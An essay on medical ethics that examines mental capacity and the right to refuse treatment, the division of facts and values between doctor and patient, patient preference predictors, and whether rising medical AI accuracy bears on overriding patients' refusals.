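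There is also a case for requiring less capacity to refuse treatment than to consent to it. A surgeon may not override a refusal merely because it is uninformed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends this point to many patients who lack the capacity to give valid consent. Few people would want a surgeon to operate on a protesting patient merely because the patient scored badly on reasoning. But if every such refusal were final, doctors could not treat a delirious man who pulls out his drip.

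### How many patients lack capacity, and who notices

In a 2011 meta-analysis, Laura Sessums and colleagues estimated how common incapacity is. Fogal and Schwan quote its figures of 2.8% among healthy elderly people, 26% among medical inpatients, 44% among nursing home residents and 68% among people with learning disabilities. Sessums and her colleagues also found that clinicians recognised incapacity in only 42% of the patients who had it. If these rates held on a typical medical ward, 26 of every 100 patients would lack capacity and staff would recognise it in about 11 of them.

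A psychiatric diagnosis does not by itself show that a patient cannot decide. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* summarises a review of 37 studies of psychiatric patients, in which a median of 29% lacked capacity to decide about treatment. One of the earliest studies tested 92 people in hospital with major depression and found that 22 were impaired in understanding, appreciation or reasoning. Even some people with delirium can decide. Ney and Karlawish describe a delirious woman, Ms F, who refused a feeding tube although she knew that she would starve without it. They conclude that her doctor had to respect her refusal.

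The proportion of patients judged incapable depends heavily on whom doctors choose to test. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* used the records of more than 17,000 patients in South London and found that this proportion fell as the Mental Capacity Act came in. The researchers suspect that doctors had previously tested only the obvious cases.

Trained assessors can agree well when they score the same test. *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* reports excellent agreement between raters on every part of the MacCAT-T. But assessors who agree on scores may still disagree about whether the patient can decide, and many doctors rely on an ordinary conversation. One psychologist assessed JB twice in one day, in the morning and the afternoon, and reached opposite conclusions. An assessor's professional background also affects the judgment.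 According to *Assessing Capacity in Psychiatric Patients With Acute Medical Illness Who Refuse Care* (2014), psychiatrists are often willing to let patients refuse care without fully understanding the medical facts, provided they have some grasp of their illness and some plan for meeting their basic needs.

### Disagreement disguised as incapacity

The Act forbids doctors to infer incapacity from an unwise choice, but a doctor who thinks a refusal is foolish can still say that the patient failed to "weigh" the information. Jackson saw signs of this in JB's case. One surgeon had written of a "window of opportunity" now that she had consented. The judge warned against treating a patient as able to follow medical advice but unable to reject it. JB's community psychiatrist even cited her rejection of the through-knee operation as evidence of incapacity, although the hospital no longer wanted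 to do that operation by the time the psychiatrist testified.

Something similar happened in *Re C*. The man's psychiatrist was sure he could not decide, but nobody had told her that his chances had improved after the smaller operation. Thorpe thought her belief that he would soon die had influenced her view of his ability to decide. In *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of hospital psychiatrists in three jurisdictions, one psychiatrist described a woman with anorexia and trouble swallowing. An assessor had found her unable to decide what to eat. After a therapist reported that certain foods were less likely to choke her than staff had thought, the psychiatrist found her able to decide. Other support may have helped her, but the case shows how closely a judgment of someone's ability to decide can follow an estimate of danger.

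Refusal also seems to prompt most capacity tests. *Weaponized beneficence* (Mirza, Angelova and colleagues, 2025) covers 122 requests for capacity assessments over two years at a New York City health centre. More than 90% came after a patient had declined some part of the recommended care. The odds of completing treatment were more than four times as high for patients found incapable as for those found capable. Mirza and colleagues wonder whether the real purpose of the assessments is protection or paternalism.

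The 90% figure shows that doctors test patients who refuse, but it does not show that the tests are unfair. Buchanan and Brock argued that doctors' recommendations usually serve patients' interests, so doctors can reasonably question a patient's capacity after a refusal when they would not after agreement. The difference in completed treatment would also be expected even if every verdict were right, because a finding of incapacity allows other people to authorise treatment. To show bias in the verdicts, a study would need to compare them with those of assessors who did not know what the patient had chosen.

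The clearer problem is with patients who accept treatment. If roughly a quarter of medical inpatients lack capacity and doctors mostly test those who refuse, many patients must be agreeing to treatment they cannot properly weigh, some of it risky, without anyone checking their capacity.

Bias may also affect whom doctors test. An earlier study, *Racial Disparities in Psychiatric Decisional Capacity Consultations*, examined 181 assessments at an American hospital in 2018 and 2019. White patients made up 53.1% of admissions but only 27.8% of capacity consultations, according to the Academy of Consultation-Liaison Psychiatry. Differences in illness could explain part of this gap, but it is probably too large for them to explain all of it. In the 2025 study, race did not predict whether a patient was found capable. That is reassuring about the results of the tests, but being tested can itself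 damage trust. *Capacity reconceptualized from assessment tool to clinical intervention* proposes that doctors weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a test before starting it, and avoid tests that are unlikely to change the treatment.

### Proposals to abandon or change the test

Fogal and Schwan propose no longer asking whether patients have capacity. They imagine two patients with identical abilities, Hansel and Gretel, who both have moderate paranoia and mania and an infected toe. Both distrust their doctors and refuse amputation. Without surgery, another infection would almost certainly kill Hansel because of his other illnesses, but doctors could treat one in Gretel. Fogal and Schwan think that doctors should override Hansel's refusal and respect Gretel's.

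Under the standard approach, doctors can reach this result by finding that Gretel has capacity and Hansel lacks it. But their minds don't differ, so that finding hides the real reason, which is that Hansel has more to lose. Fogal and Schwan want doctors to rate how autonomous a decision is on a scale, then weigh that rating openly against the patient's welfare and values. Above some level of autonomy, which most adults could reach, the patient's choice would be final.

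This would be more honest, and it would give Hansel something definite to challenge. It would also make welfare an official factor in deciding whether to respect a refusal. The judges in *Re C* and JB's case could reject medical evidence partly because the law required them to disregard the patient's welfare. If doctors could argue that a patient had only moderate autonomy and was in great danger, people with schizophrenia would probably lose more of these cases. Someone who rejects the verdict on Hansel can avoid the problem by dropping the sliding scale and accepting that some impaired people will make fatal choices.

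The psychiatrist Jacob Appel, whose approach Mirza and colleagues support, would keep the test but tie it more closely to the patient's values and goals. JB's wish to keep her leg would then count as a reason, whatever her surgeons thought of it. But serious illness can change what people care about, and an assessor who expects a patient's values to stay the same may mistake a sincere change of mind for a symptom.

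## Whether doctors can supply the facts and patients the values

JB's surgeons could tell her what an amputation would do for the wound on her leg, but not how much the leg was worth to her. For this reason, many doctors and philosophers say that the doctor should supply the facts, by reporting what each treatment would probably do, and the patient should supply the values, by deciding which results matter most. On this view, C did not overrule her doctors' medical judgment about her kidneys. They estimated her chances, and she decided whether those chances were worth the dialysis.

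*Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) quotes several supporters of this division of labour before criticising it. The bluntest, the physician David Eddy, wrote that once the evidence has been gathered, doctors should ideally play no part in the decision: "What matters is what Mrs. Smith thinks."

### Veatch on what medical training leaves out

The bioethicist Robert Veatch argued that expertise in medicine does not carry over to judgements of value. Every treatment decision includes a judgement about what is best for the patient, and he thought doctors were badly placed to make it. Groll (2011), in *What Health Care Providers Know*, presents the argument as a dilemma. A doctor who aims only at her patient's health will leave out his work, money and faith, and few patients want as much health as possible whatever else they must give up. If she aims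 at his well-being as a whole, she is judging matters her training never covered.

Veatch added that the problem arises even within medicine. Doctors try to prolong life, cure disease and relieve suffering, and these goals often conflict. A doctor may know exactly how well a drug dulls pain and how drowsy it makes people, but she can't work out from that how much pain a patient should put up with for an extra hour awake.

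Groll thinks Veatch goes too far. His example is Horace Johnson, a 40-year-old diabetic who may die unless surgeons remove his gangrenous little toe. A psychiatrist finds him competent, and he refuses the operation. If he refuses because he thinks it won't work, he and his doctor both want to get rid of the gangrene and disagree only about how, so she can answer him with evidence. But if he would rather die with ten toes than live with nine, they disagree about what to aim for, and no study could show that he is wrong.

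Johnson might also say that God will cure him. If he means that God usually cures people with his kind of gangrene, his doctor can check how many of them recover without surgery. If he means only that God will cure *him*, he and his doctor still share an aim, but no data could settle their dispute in time to help.

Many disagreements on a ward are about means, and the doctor often knows best in those. Groll also points out that people can know the answer to a question without having expertise in it. Johnson's doctor may well know that a toe is not worth dying for, but she knows it as any sensible person does and should take care not to present it as a medical finding.

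This is a good reply to Veatch's scepticism, but it leaves most of the division of labour intact. The doctor's opinion about ends has no more professional weight than a hospital porter's. Her one advantage is that she may have seen many patients after they lost a toe or a foot and can report how they felt a year later. Those reports are facts that Johnson ought to hear. They don't settle what he should care about, but they might change his mind.

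### When the longer life is the wrong choice

In the 1970s doctors could treat early lung cancer with surgery or radiation. Surgery gave patients a better chance of surviving five years, but some died during the operation or soon after. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer and found them very reluctant to risk immediate death. When the researchers combined these attitudes with the survival data, they found that radiation was the better treatment for several patients, even though surgery offered a longer life on average.

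The survival figures from a later experiment by McNeil and others show how this can happen. Of every 100 patients who had surgery, 90 survived the treatment, 68 were alive after one year and 34 after five. Of every 100 who had radiation, all survived the treatment, 77 were alive after one year and 22 after five. For a man who cares only about being alive at one year and at five, radiation gives 9 more chances in 100 of reaching the first date, and surgery gives 12 more of reaching the second. He should choose radiation if reaching one year matters to him more than 12/9 (about 1.33) times as much as reaching five.

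A man whose first grandchild is due in the spring may well put the ratio above that, while the father of a toddler may put it far below. Nothing in oncology determines what the ratio should be. A doctor who recommends surgery because of its five-year survival rate has in effect set the value of reaching one year at zero, perhaps without noticing. Pauker and McNeil (1981) objected to measures like five-year survival for this reason and instead used utility theory, which gives each outcome a number for how much the patient values it and weights that number by the outcome's probability.

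The medical facts have changed since then. *Comparison of surgical and radiotherapy outcomes in octogenarians* (2025) still found the old pattern in American patients in their eighties. Those who had surgery did worse for the first seven months, but their median survival was 67 months, against 33 with radiation. Surgeons probably operated on the fitter patients, which would exaggerate the difference. Newer, tightly focused radiation may remove the conflict for some people. If it is better both early and late, they no longer have to weigh survival at one year against survival at five. MD Anderson's *Stereotactic Ablative Radiotherapy achieves better overall survival than surgery* reported three-year survival of 95% with focused radiation and 79% with surgery, but the randomised trials behind those figures had only 58 patients.

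In 1981, patients with cancer of the larynx, or voice box, had a better chance of survival if surgeons removed the larynx, but radiation was more likely to save their speech. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker put this choice to 37 healthy volunteers (12 firefighters and 25 executives). About 20% would have chosen radiation, accepting a shorter life expectancy to keep their voices.

None of these volunteers had cancer, as Wise, Fried and colleagues objected in *Speech and Survival*. People who are ill do seem to give survival a higher priority. *Could Primary Chemoradiotherapy in T2 Glottic Cancers Yield Results Comparable* (2021) reports that cure and survival came first in all 20 studies in a review of patients' preferences in head and neck cancer. Patients were also more willing than healthy people to undergo harsh treatment for a chance of a longer life.

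But a minority of patients still disagree. In *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life*, 20% of patients said they would give up some life expectancy to keep their voice or their earlier quality of life. Their doctors and other carers overestimated this willingness, since 46% of them believed their patients would make that trade. In Cancer Research UK's *A study looking at how people with cancer of the larynx make decisions about treatment*, professionals made the opposite mistake. They rated life after surgery with more side effects at 0.51 on a scale where 1 means hardly any loss, while patients rated it at 0.46. The gap is small, but the two studies suggest that clinicians can misjudge patients' values in either direction, so they have to ask patients what they value.

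### Four ways to run a consultation

Asking is not always enough, because patients may not know what they want. Emanuel and Emanuel compare four kinds of doctor and imagine each advising a 43-year-old woman whose breast tumour has not reached her lymph nodes. She has recently divorced and gone back to work as a legal aide. At the time, removing the lump and giving radiation offered the same chance of surviving ten years as removing the breast, about 80%. Experts disagreed about whether chemotherapy would help someone like her.

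The *paternalistic* doctor tells her that radiation is best and that he has already asked the radiation therapist to see her. He also urges chemotherapy, saying that a few months of hardship are worth the possible extra years. The *informative* doctor explains the options and the percentages, mentions a chemotherapy trial she could join, and offers any other facts she wants. He follows the division between facts and values strictly and makes no recommendation.

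The *interpretive* doctor gives her much the same information, then talks with her about her life. He suggests that she wants to fight the cancer while keeping a healthy self-image and some time away from hospitals, which favors radiation without chemotherapy, and he asks whether he has understood her. The *deliberative* doctor also discusses what she *ought* to value. He recommends joining the trial, partly because the care is excellent and partly because she would help future patients, as earlier volunteers had helped her.

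Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative doctor. They object to the informative doctor mainly because he assumes that patients arrive with clear and settled values. People are often unsure what they want, and they can also have second-order desires, or desires about their desires, such as a smoker's wish not to crave cigarettes. They describe a woman of 65 who had firmly decided against more chemotherapy if her leukaemia came back. When it came back a few months before the birth of her first grandchild, she no longer knew what to do, and more data on survival rates would not have helped her much.

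The deliberative model also has problems. Doctors have no special knowledge of how health ranks against other goods, as Veatch said, and two doctors may give the same patient opposite moral advice. Emanuel and Emanuel reply that patients already choose doctors partly for their values, for example by picking an obstetrician who orders few prenatal tests. But a patient in an emergency ward gets whichever doctor is on duty. Appealing to the good of future patients, however admirable, also means asking the woman with breast cancer to consider other people's good as well as her own.

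The interpretive doctor seems the safest of the four for a patient in doubt, because he helps her work out what she wants without judging it. But Emanuel and Emanuel concede that a hurried doctor may present his own values as hers, and that a frightened patient may agree. The clinicians who misjudged how many laryngectomy patients would trade life for speech show how easily this could happen.

Most Western medical bodies now recommend *shared decision-making*, in which doctor and patient decide together. Emanuel and Emanuel suspected that this was often the informative model under a new name, since many of its advocates still left the facts to the doctor and the values to the patient. They made an exception for the psychiatrist Jay Katz, who thought patients came to understand their own aims through conversation. The Council of Europe's *Theoretical framework of the doctor-patient relationship*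 still relies on their four models.

### The values inside the facts

Doctors can't always supply pure facts, because some diagnoses depend on value judgments. In 2017 American heart specialists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. The share of American adults classed as having the condition rose from about 32% to about 46%, though their blood pressure hadn't changed. The evidence shows that the risk of strokes and heart attacks rises gradually with blood pressure, so setting a threshold means deciding how much risk justifies the worry, cost and side effects of treatment. A starker example is homosexuality, which American psychiatrists listed as a mental disorder until 1973. The change owed at least as much to a new view of what counts as a harm as to new data.

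The phrase "medically indicated" also hides value judgements. Few people object to growth hormone for a child whose body makes almost none. The case is harder for a healthy 14-year-old boy who is shorter than most of his classmates and makes a little less of the hormone than usual. Two years of daily injections might add a centimetre or two to his height. Whether the drug is indicated depends on how bad it is to be short, and the boy, his parents and the insurer may disagree about that. Under the *McCulloch* rule, a doctor can rule out an option on the basis of a judgement like this without telling the patient about it.

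Sometimes a doctor and a patient use the same word for different aims. Groll describes a patient who wants a surgeon to remove a healthy leg because she feels it does not belong to her body. She and her doctor both say they want her to be as healthy as possible. They disagree about what health is, although they seem to disagree about how to achieve it.

The way doctors present facts can also change what patients prefer. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil and other researchers asked 238 patients with various chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer. Surgery became much more attractive when the researchers gave the chance of living instead of the equivalent chance of dying, and it also became more attractive when they named the treatments instead of leaving them unidentified. These effects influenced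 physicians as much as the patients and students. A doctor has to describe the risk in some way, so even a careful doctor who only means to inform will influence the choice.

Patients also supply facts. Popowicz (2021), in *Doctor Knows Best*, recalls telling a dermatologist that his spreading rash might be a reaction to a new mattress. The doctor told him to "forget about the mattress", and he did. Popowicz thinks that doctors have real authority over how to weigh such evidence, but that patients may have evidence their doctors lack. He also accepts that medical knowledge does not fully cover patients' preferences.

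These objections show that the line between facts and values is blurred, but it is still useful. A doctor can tell a man with a blood pressure of 135/85 how many strokes treatment would prevent among a hundred people like him, without using the word "disease". She can give both the chance of living and the chance of dying. But nobody can uncover every hidden value in a ten-minute appointment, and the doctor will usually decide which ones to bring up.

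### Predicting what a patient would want

If a patient's values are partly facts about her, somebody else might know them. Medicine relies on this when a patient can no longer decide. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) notes that most people leave no instructions, so relatives or others close to them, called surrogates, usually choose for them. In many countries a surrogate must use *substituted judgement*, choosing what the patient would have chosen even if the surrogate disagrees.

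Surrogates are not very good at predicting what patients would want. The best-known review, by David Shalowitz and colleagues in 2006, pooled 16 studies and found that surrogates were right 68% of the time. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) likewise cites a review in which they were wrong in about a third of cases. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) calls them no more reliable than chance. That is too harsh if chance means a coin toss. But if 70% of patients would refuse a treatment, someone who knew nothing about the patient and always guessed "refuse" would be right slightly more often than the average surrogate.

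Annette Rid and David Wendler built on this idea in 2014 with the Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) explains, they proposed to survey large numbers of people about their circumstances, attitudes and the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use characteristics such as age, religion and occupation to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. Rid and Wendler expected the model to be at least as accurate as surrogates. The obvious worry is that it would treat an 80-year-old Catholic woman as typical of that group even if she had spent her life disagreeing with other Catholics.

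Brian Earp and colleagues answered this in 2024 with a personalised version, the P4. This would be a large language model trained on the patient's own emails, posts and other records, so that its answers would resemble those she might have given. Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that this fails whether or not the records show what the patient wanted. If they do, her family and doctors should read them directly, which would preserve context that a model would lose. If they don't, the model's answers will reflect what people like her tend to want, but sound like her own view.

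The dilemma is a good warning about invented evidence, but it leaves out the most likely case. A patient may never have written about ventilators but have left a thousand messages about her mother's last illness, her dread of hospitals and her wish to see her sons settled. Her family can't tell what she would want from any one message, and no relative will read them all overnight, but a model might find a pattern in them. Having the model point the family to the passages would be safer than having it answer for her, because the family could then check its interpretation.

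Defences of personalised prediction, including *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), stress that surrogates find these decisions very stressful and that there is often no medically superior option. But *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* said in June 2026 that research had not yet shown whether AI predicts patients' preferences even as accurately as surrogates do. It also cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways, which limits how accurate any predictor, human or machine, can be. Even a perfect predictor would not settle whether doctors could use it to override a patient who can speak for herself.

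AI that advises on treatment raises the opposite problem, because it can supply values the patient does not hold. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, examined IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted cancer treatments into green, amber and red groups and ranked them by survival. Such a system would have put surgery above radiation for every lung cancer patient in McNeil's first study, including those for whom radiation was better. McDougall feared a return to paternalism in which the values were fixed and hidden, and called for systems that rank treatments by each patient's own aims. A reply, *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, objected that she had confused giving advice with making decisions. The patient could still refuse the top-ranked treatment, but if nobody tells her that the ranking assumes she wants to live as long as possible, she may mistake a judgement about her values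 for a medical fact.

### Aims for citizens and means for experts

Defenders of democracy can use a similar division of labour to answer Plato. The philosopher Thomas Christiano, in *The Rule of the Many* (1996), argued that citizens should choose their society's aims and the trade-offs among them, while politicians, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. On this view, a voter does not need to understand central banking, just as Nadine Montgomery did not need to know how to deliver a baby. Citizens do need some assurance that the experts are pursuing the citizens' aims and not their own, and Christiano looked partly to competition among parties and interest groups to provide it. Emanuel and Emanuel also compared medicine with government, likening the interpretive doctor to a cabinet minister advising a head of state.

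The usual objection is that aims and means cannot be separated so neatly. Suppose voters want to halve their country's carbon emissions. A fuel tax, new nuclear plants or a ban on petrol cars might each achieve this. The tax would cost people who drive long distances to work the most, the plants would leave radioactive waste near somebody's town, and the ban would hurt people who cannot afford a new car. If experts choose among these as mere means, they also choose who is made worse off. Voters may also agree on an aim such as "a healthy economy" only because they mean different things by it, like Groll's patient and her doctor.

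Christiano can reply that such costs are trade-offs, which he leaves to citizens. That seems right in principle, but citizens can't weigh a trade-off until someone tells them it exists. A lung cancer patient learns that he must weigh one year against five only when a doctor shows him the survival figures, and he can then think it over and come back with questions. Voters get much less chance to do this, and the experts who describe the options can leave some out. Voters also have to settle on one policy, such as a single fuel tax, whereas one patient can choose radiation and another surgery.

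## Why refusal is protected: fallible doctors or sovereign patients

A doctor may know the medical facts, listen carefully to what her patient cares about, and still be sure that his refusal of treatment is a mistake. The law does not let her treat him anyway, and writers on medical ethics explain this in two main ways. The *fallibility rationale* is that doctors make too many mistakes, and know too little about their patients' lives, to have the power to override their refusals. The *autonomy rationale* is that the decision belongs to the patient even when the doctor is right.

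Both rationales support C's right to stop dialysis, since her doctors' prognosis had changed and it was her body on the machine. When a doctor is very unlikely to be wrong, fallibility gives less reason to protect a refusal, but the patient's authority over her own body still protects it.

### How doctors go wrong

Patients usually care more about their own good than their doctors do, and know more about it. They also need protection from neglectful doctors and from confident ones who are mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the simplest reason for requiring consent.

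*Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* (Brown, 2024) collects evidence that doctors are weaker on the facts than patients assume. In the research it cites, between 28% and 40% of doctors got at least one of three simple questions wrong, such as turning a percentage into a number out of 1,000. Many also misread screening tests. Suppose 10 women in 1,000 have breast cancer, and a scan detects 9 of them but also wrongly flags 89 healthy women. Only 9 of the 98 women who test positive have cancer, or about 1 in 11, so a doctor who tells all 98 that they almost certainly have it will frighten many healthy women.

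The research that doctors rely on also has faults. Scientists are under pressure to find impressive results, and Brown thinks that published studies overstate the benefits of treatment and understate the harms. Articles often describe benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute ones. A drug that cuts the risk of a stroke from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 "halves" it, while a side effect that strikes 1 patient in 1,000 sounds negligible, even though the drug prevents a stroke in the same number of patients.

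Brown still thinks evidence-based medicine has been hugely valuable, and that these biases matter most where a treatment does only slightly more good than harm. They give little reason to doubt a surgeon who wants to remove a gangrenous toe.

A legal power to override refusals would go to tired, careless and prejudiced doctors as well as good ones. Even without that power, Ms B's hospital kept her on the ventilator after accepting that she could decide. Patients who expected to be treated by force might also stop going to the doctor or hide their symptoms.

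If the right to refuse rests only on doctors' fallibility, it is hard to defend when nobody doubts that the patient is wrong. Her doctors and family may agree that she is, and a year later she may agree with them. Some writers who describe their view as Confucian would give the decision to the family, which knows the patient well and consists of several people instead of one. If accuracy were all that mattered, it would be hard to explain why one frightened patient's choice should override theirs.

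### When overriding would turn out better

A simple sum shows how good a doctor would have to be. Let *e* be the probability that she is wrong about which treatment is medically best, and *v* the probability that the medically best treatment fails to fit the patient's aims. Overriding his refusal is right only if she has the medicine right and the treatment suits him. If the two are independent, the probability of that is:

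(1 − *e*) × (1 − *v*)

Suppose an ordinary doctor is wrong 20% of the time and *v* is 0.15. Overriding the patient is then right with probability 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. For a superb doctor who is wrong only 1% of the time, the probability is 0.99 × 0.85, or about 0.84. If the patient would choose rightly 80% of the time on his own, the ordinary doctor would make things worse by overriding him, while the superb doctor would make them slightly better. The break-even point is an error rate of just under 6%.

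Even a doctor who never made a medical mistake would be right only 85% of the time. If the patient was right 90% of the time, no amount of medical knowledge would justify overriding him on these grounds. The doctor would have to learn more about what the patient wanted.

In this calculation, every choice is either right or wrong, and a medically wrong treatment never suits the patient by luck. Its least safe assumption is that averages for all patients also hold for those who refuse. People who refuse are probably more likely to have unusual aims, like the lung cancer patients who cared more about the next year than about the fifth. If *v* were 0.40 among refusers, a medically perfect doctor would be right only 60% of the time. But refusers may also be more frightened or confused, which would lower the patient's 80%.

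The sum also leaves out how bad each mistake is. A doctor who wrongly accepts a refusal may let a patient die who would have been grateful for treatment, while one who wrongly overrides a refusal may remove a leg that the patient valued more than his life. Force is also harmful in itself. To treat C against her will, doctors would have had to sedate her heavily every few days.

The sum also leaves out the patient's ability to listen. If a superb doctor explains the options and her record is plain to see, most patients will take her advice, and their accuracy will rise well above 80%. Overriding a patient should therefore be compared with advising him, and force can add much less when the advice comes from a very good doctor.

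### How accurate medical AI has become

On some tasks *e* has already fallen a long way. In October 2026 *Science* published a test of MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system. According to 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese technology report, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed about 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors who could look things up correctly diagnosed about 36%.

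In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another picks up to three tests per round, a third argues against the others' preferred options, a fourth watches costs, and a fifth checks the work. One patient had been falling over for months, with weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. The ordinary GPT-5 model investigated nerve disease and never found the cause. MAI-DxO identified that the patient had had a gastric bypass and ate little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and found scurvy.

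The doctors in the comparison were generalists, who would normally send such patients to a specialist (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). The system also chose cheaper tests by the researchers' estimates, though *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026) stresses that the whole comparison took place in a controlled simulation. The gap is still enormous, but the journal's cases are puzzles, so a 64% error rate on them is weak evidence of how often a family doctor is wrong in everyday practice.

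*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with AI systems on 150 primary-care cases. On a 100-point scale for choosing tests, physicians scored 66.9, Opus, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, scored 90.3, and Doctorina, a specialised medical system, scored 89.4. For initial treatment, physicians scored 61.2, Opus 86.6 and Doctorina 83.7. Physicians were rated poor or very poor in 20.7% of cases, compared with 4.7% for Opus, 5.3% for Doctorina and 6.7% for OpenAI's GPT.

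These shares happen to fall on either side of the break-even point. If a poor verdict counts as a medical error and *v* stays at 0.15, overriding would be right about 67% of the time on the physicians' advice and 81% on Opus's. The figure for Doctorina would also be just above the patient's 80%, and the figure for GPT just below it. A poor plan is not quite a wrong recommendation, and the other two numbers are invented. Still, AI advice is now accurate enough that the fallibility rationale could start to favour overriding people.

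The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) says doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. That seems to conflict with the treatment scores, on which even the weakest AI system scored slightly higher than the physicians. Perhaps written cases mainly test medical knowledge, while choosing a treatment for an actual patient also depends on finding out what she wants. If so, AI has reduced *e* much more than *v*.

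Researchers also have to decide who scores the answers. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) drew on 9,217 responses scored by 160 clinicians and found that leading AI models often disagree with physicians and with each other when scoring answers. The researchers trained a model on physicians' scores. It was more consistent, and they used it to reproduce the main findings of five influential studies of medical AI. This makes it less likely that AI's good results come from lenient scoring.

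For now, a human doctor advised by AI would usually decide whether to override a patient's refusal. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) suggests that the advice would make her more accurate on average, but that she might also repeat the AI's mistakes. A patient who asked for a second opinion might then get the same mistake from another doctor using the same model.

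### Dworkin's two views of autonomy

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin doubted that accuracy was the reason to respect people's choices. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he contrasted two explanations of why people should respect a choice that seems bad for the chooser. On the *evidentiary view*, which applies the fallibility rationale to all of life, each person generally knows her own interests better than anyone else does, so a general right to decide will make people better off in the long run, even though some choose badly.

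Dworkin objected that people have a right to act against their interests, even knowingly. Many smokers agree that smoking is bad for them overall and smoke anyway. A defender of the evidentiary view could reply that the state would do more harm than good by policing smokers. But Dworkin also described a patient who refuses treatment she knows she needs because she thinks other people need it more. She and her doctor agree about her interests, so her better knowledge of them cannot be why he must respect her refusal.

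Dworkin preferred the *integrity view*, on which autonomy makes each person responsible for shaping her life according to her own character and convictions. It allows us "to lead our own lives rather than being led along them". Someone may therefore make an informed choice to die rather than lose a leg, because she is entitled to live by her own values even if her doctors don't share them. Dworkin knew that people are often weak, capricious or inconsistent, but he thought the right protects a general capacity to live by one's values, and that people who have this capacity are free not to use it well.

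Dworkin accepted that people with serious dementia have lost the capacity that the integrity view protects and have no autonomy-based right to refuse treatment, though others must still act in their interests. The view doesn't account for the unease most people would feel, at least to some degree, about a surgeon operating on a woman with dementia who was shouting at him to stop, even if the operation was good for her.

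### Other grounds for the patient's authority

Mill was a utilitarian who judged rules by their effect on welfare, although his claim that each person is sovereign over her own body and mind sounds like an appeal to autonomy. He relied heavily on the idea that people know their own good best. Critics reply that welfare cannot support his absolute ban on paternalism, because interfering with people sometimes makes them better off.

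In *Mill versus paternalism*, Arneson (1980) defended the ban by separating freedom from autonomy. Freedom is the opportunity to act on one's desires, while autonomy is the right to make voluntary self-regarding choices and take responsibility for the results. Forced dialysis might have given C many more years of choices, and in that sense more freedom, but it would have taken this choice away from her.

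Followers of Immanuel Kant appeal to dignity instead. The philosopher Alan Donagan argued that every human being has a unique dignity, so nobody may interfere with a person's pursuit of happiness as that person conceives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant himself was concerned with what people could rationally consent to, not with what they had actually agreed to. On that test, a surgeon might justify amputating a toe without the patient's agreement by arguing that any rational person could consent to it.

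John Locke wrote that "every Man has a Property in his own Person". If patients own their bodies, a doctor who treats them without permission is a kind of trespasser, even if their reasons for refusing are foolish. But property owners don't usually have a right to a full explanation before they let someone in, so self-ownership doesn't explain why doctors must inform their patients. It may also just restate the right to refuse, since owning one's body may mean little more than having the final say over it.

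On another view, the danger is *domination*, or living under someone else's arbitrary power. A patient whose doctor could override her but chooses not to still depends on that doctor's goodwill. This explains a lot about hospitals, where patients are ill and know much less than the people treating them. It explains less about C's case, because her hospital asked a judge for permission, and a judge who hears both sides and gives reasons does not have arbitrary power. Walker's (2020) related idea that a doctor should respect patients' equal standing as competent members of society fits her case better. A judge who overrode C, even after a fair hearing, would have told her that she may not make decisions that other capable adults may make.

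The last of these grounds is the special relation people have to their bodies. Gerald Dworkin, another philosopher, pointed out that he could move out of a house he disliked, but "I cannot move from my body." Bodily integrity explains why doctors need permission to cut and inject. It is a weaker objection to measures that don't touch the patient, such as a fine for anyone who skips an appointment.

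### A mistaken refusal and a harmless touch

Two hard cases help separate these ideas. In the first, the patient described earlier refuses an urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple fact, so his refusal doesn't reflect his values. On the integrity view, it is hard to see what the operation would violate. On the fallibility rationale, the surgeon should probably go ahead, because everyone can see the mistake.

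Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, argued that the state may stop people from harming themselves when their conduct is substantially involuntary. This is *soft paternalism*, which interferes only with choices that are uninformed or not voluntary. *Hard paternalism* also overrides informed, voluntary choices. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) adapts an example from Mill, imagining a person about to step onto an unstable bridge and a bystander who shares no language with her. Few people would object if the bystander held her back until an interpreter arrived.

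Yet the surgeon may not strap the mistaken patient to the table and operate. The person stopped at the bridge can decide for herself again within minutes, but the patient would wake up after the operation was done. The surgeon would also have to cut him open. Bodily integrity explains much of the difference, as does the idea that a person's refusal can bar others from his body even if he knows too little to give valid consent.

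In the second case, a surgeon operating on an unconscious man's knee also checks his testicles for cancer, finds nothing, and never tells anyone. The check is a serious wrong, even though it does him no harm and, because he was not doing anything at the time, blocks none of his plans. Studying a mole on his cheek from across a desk would be at most a trivial wrong.

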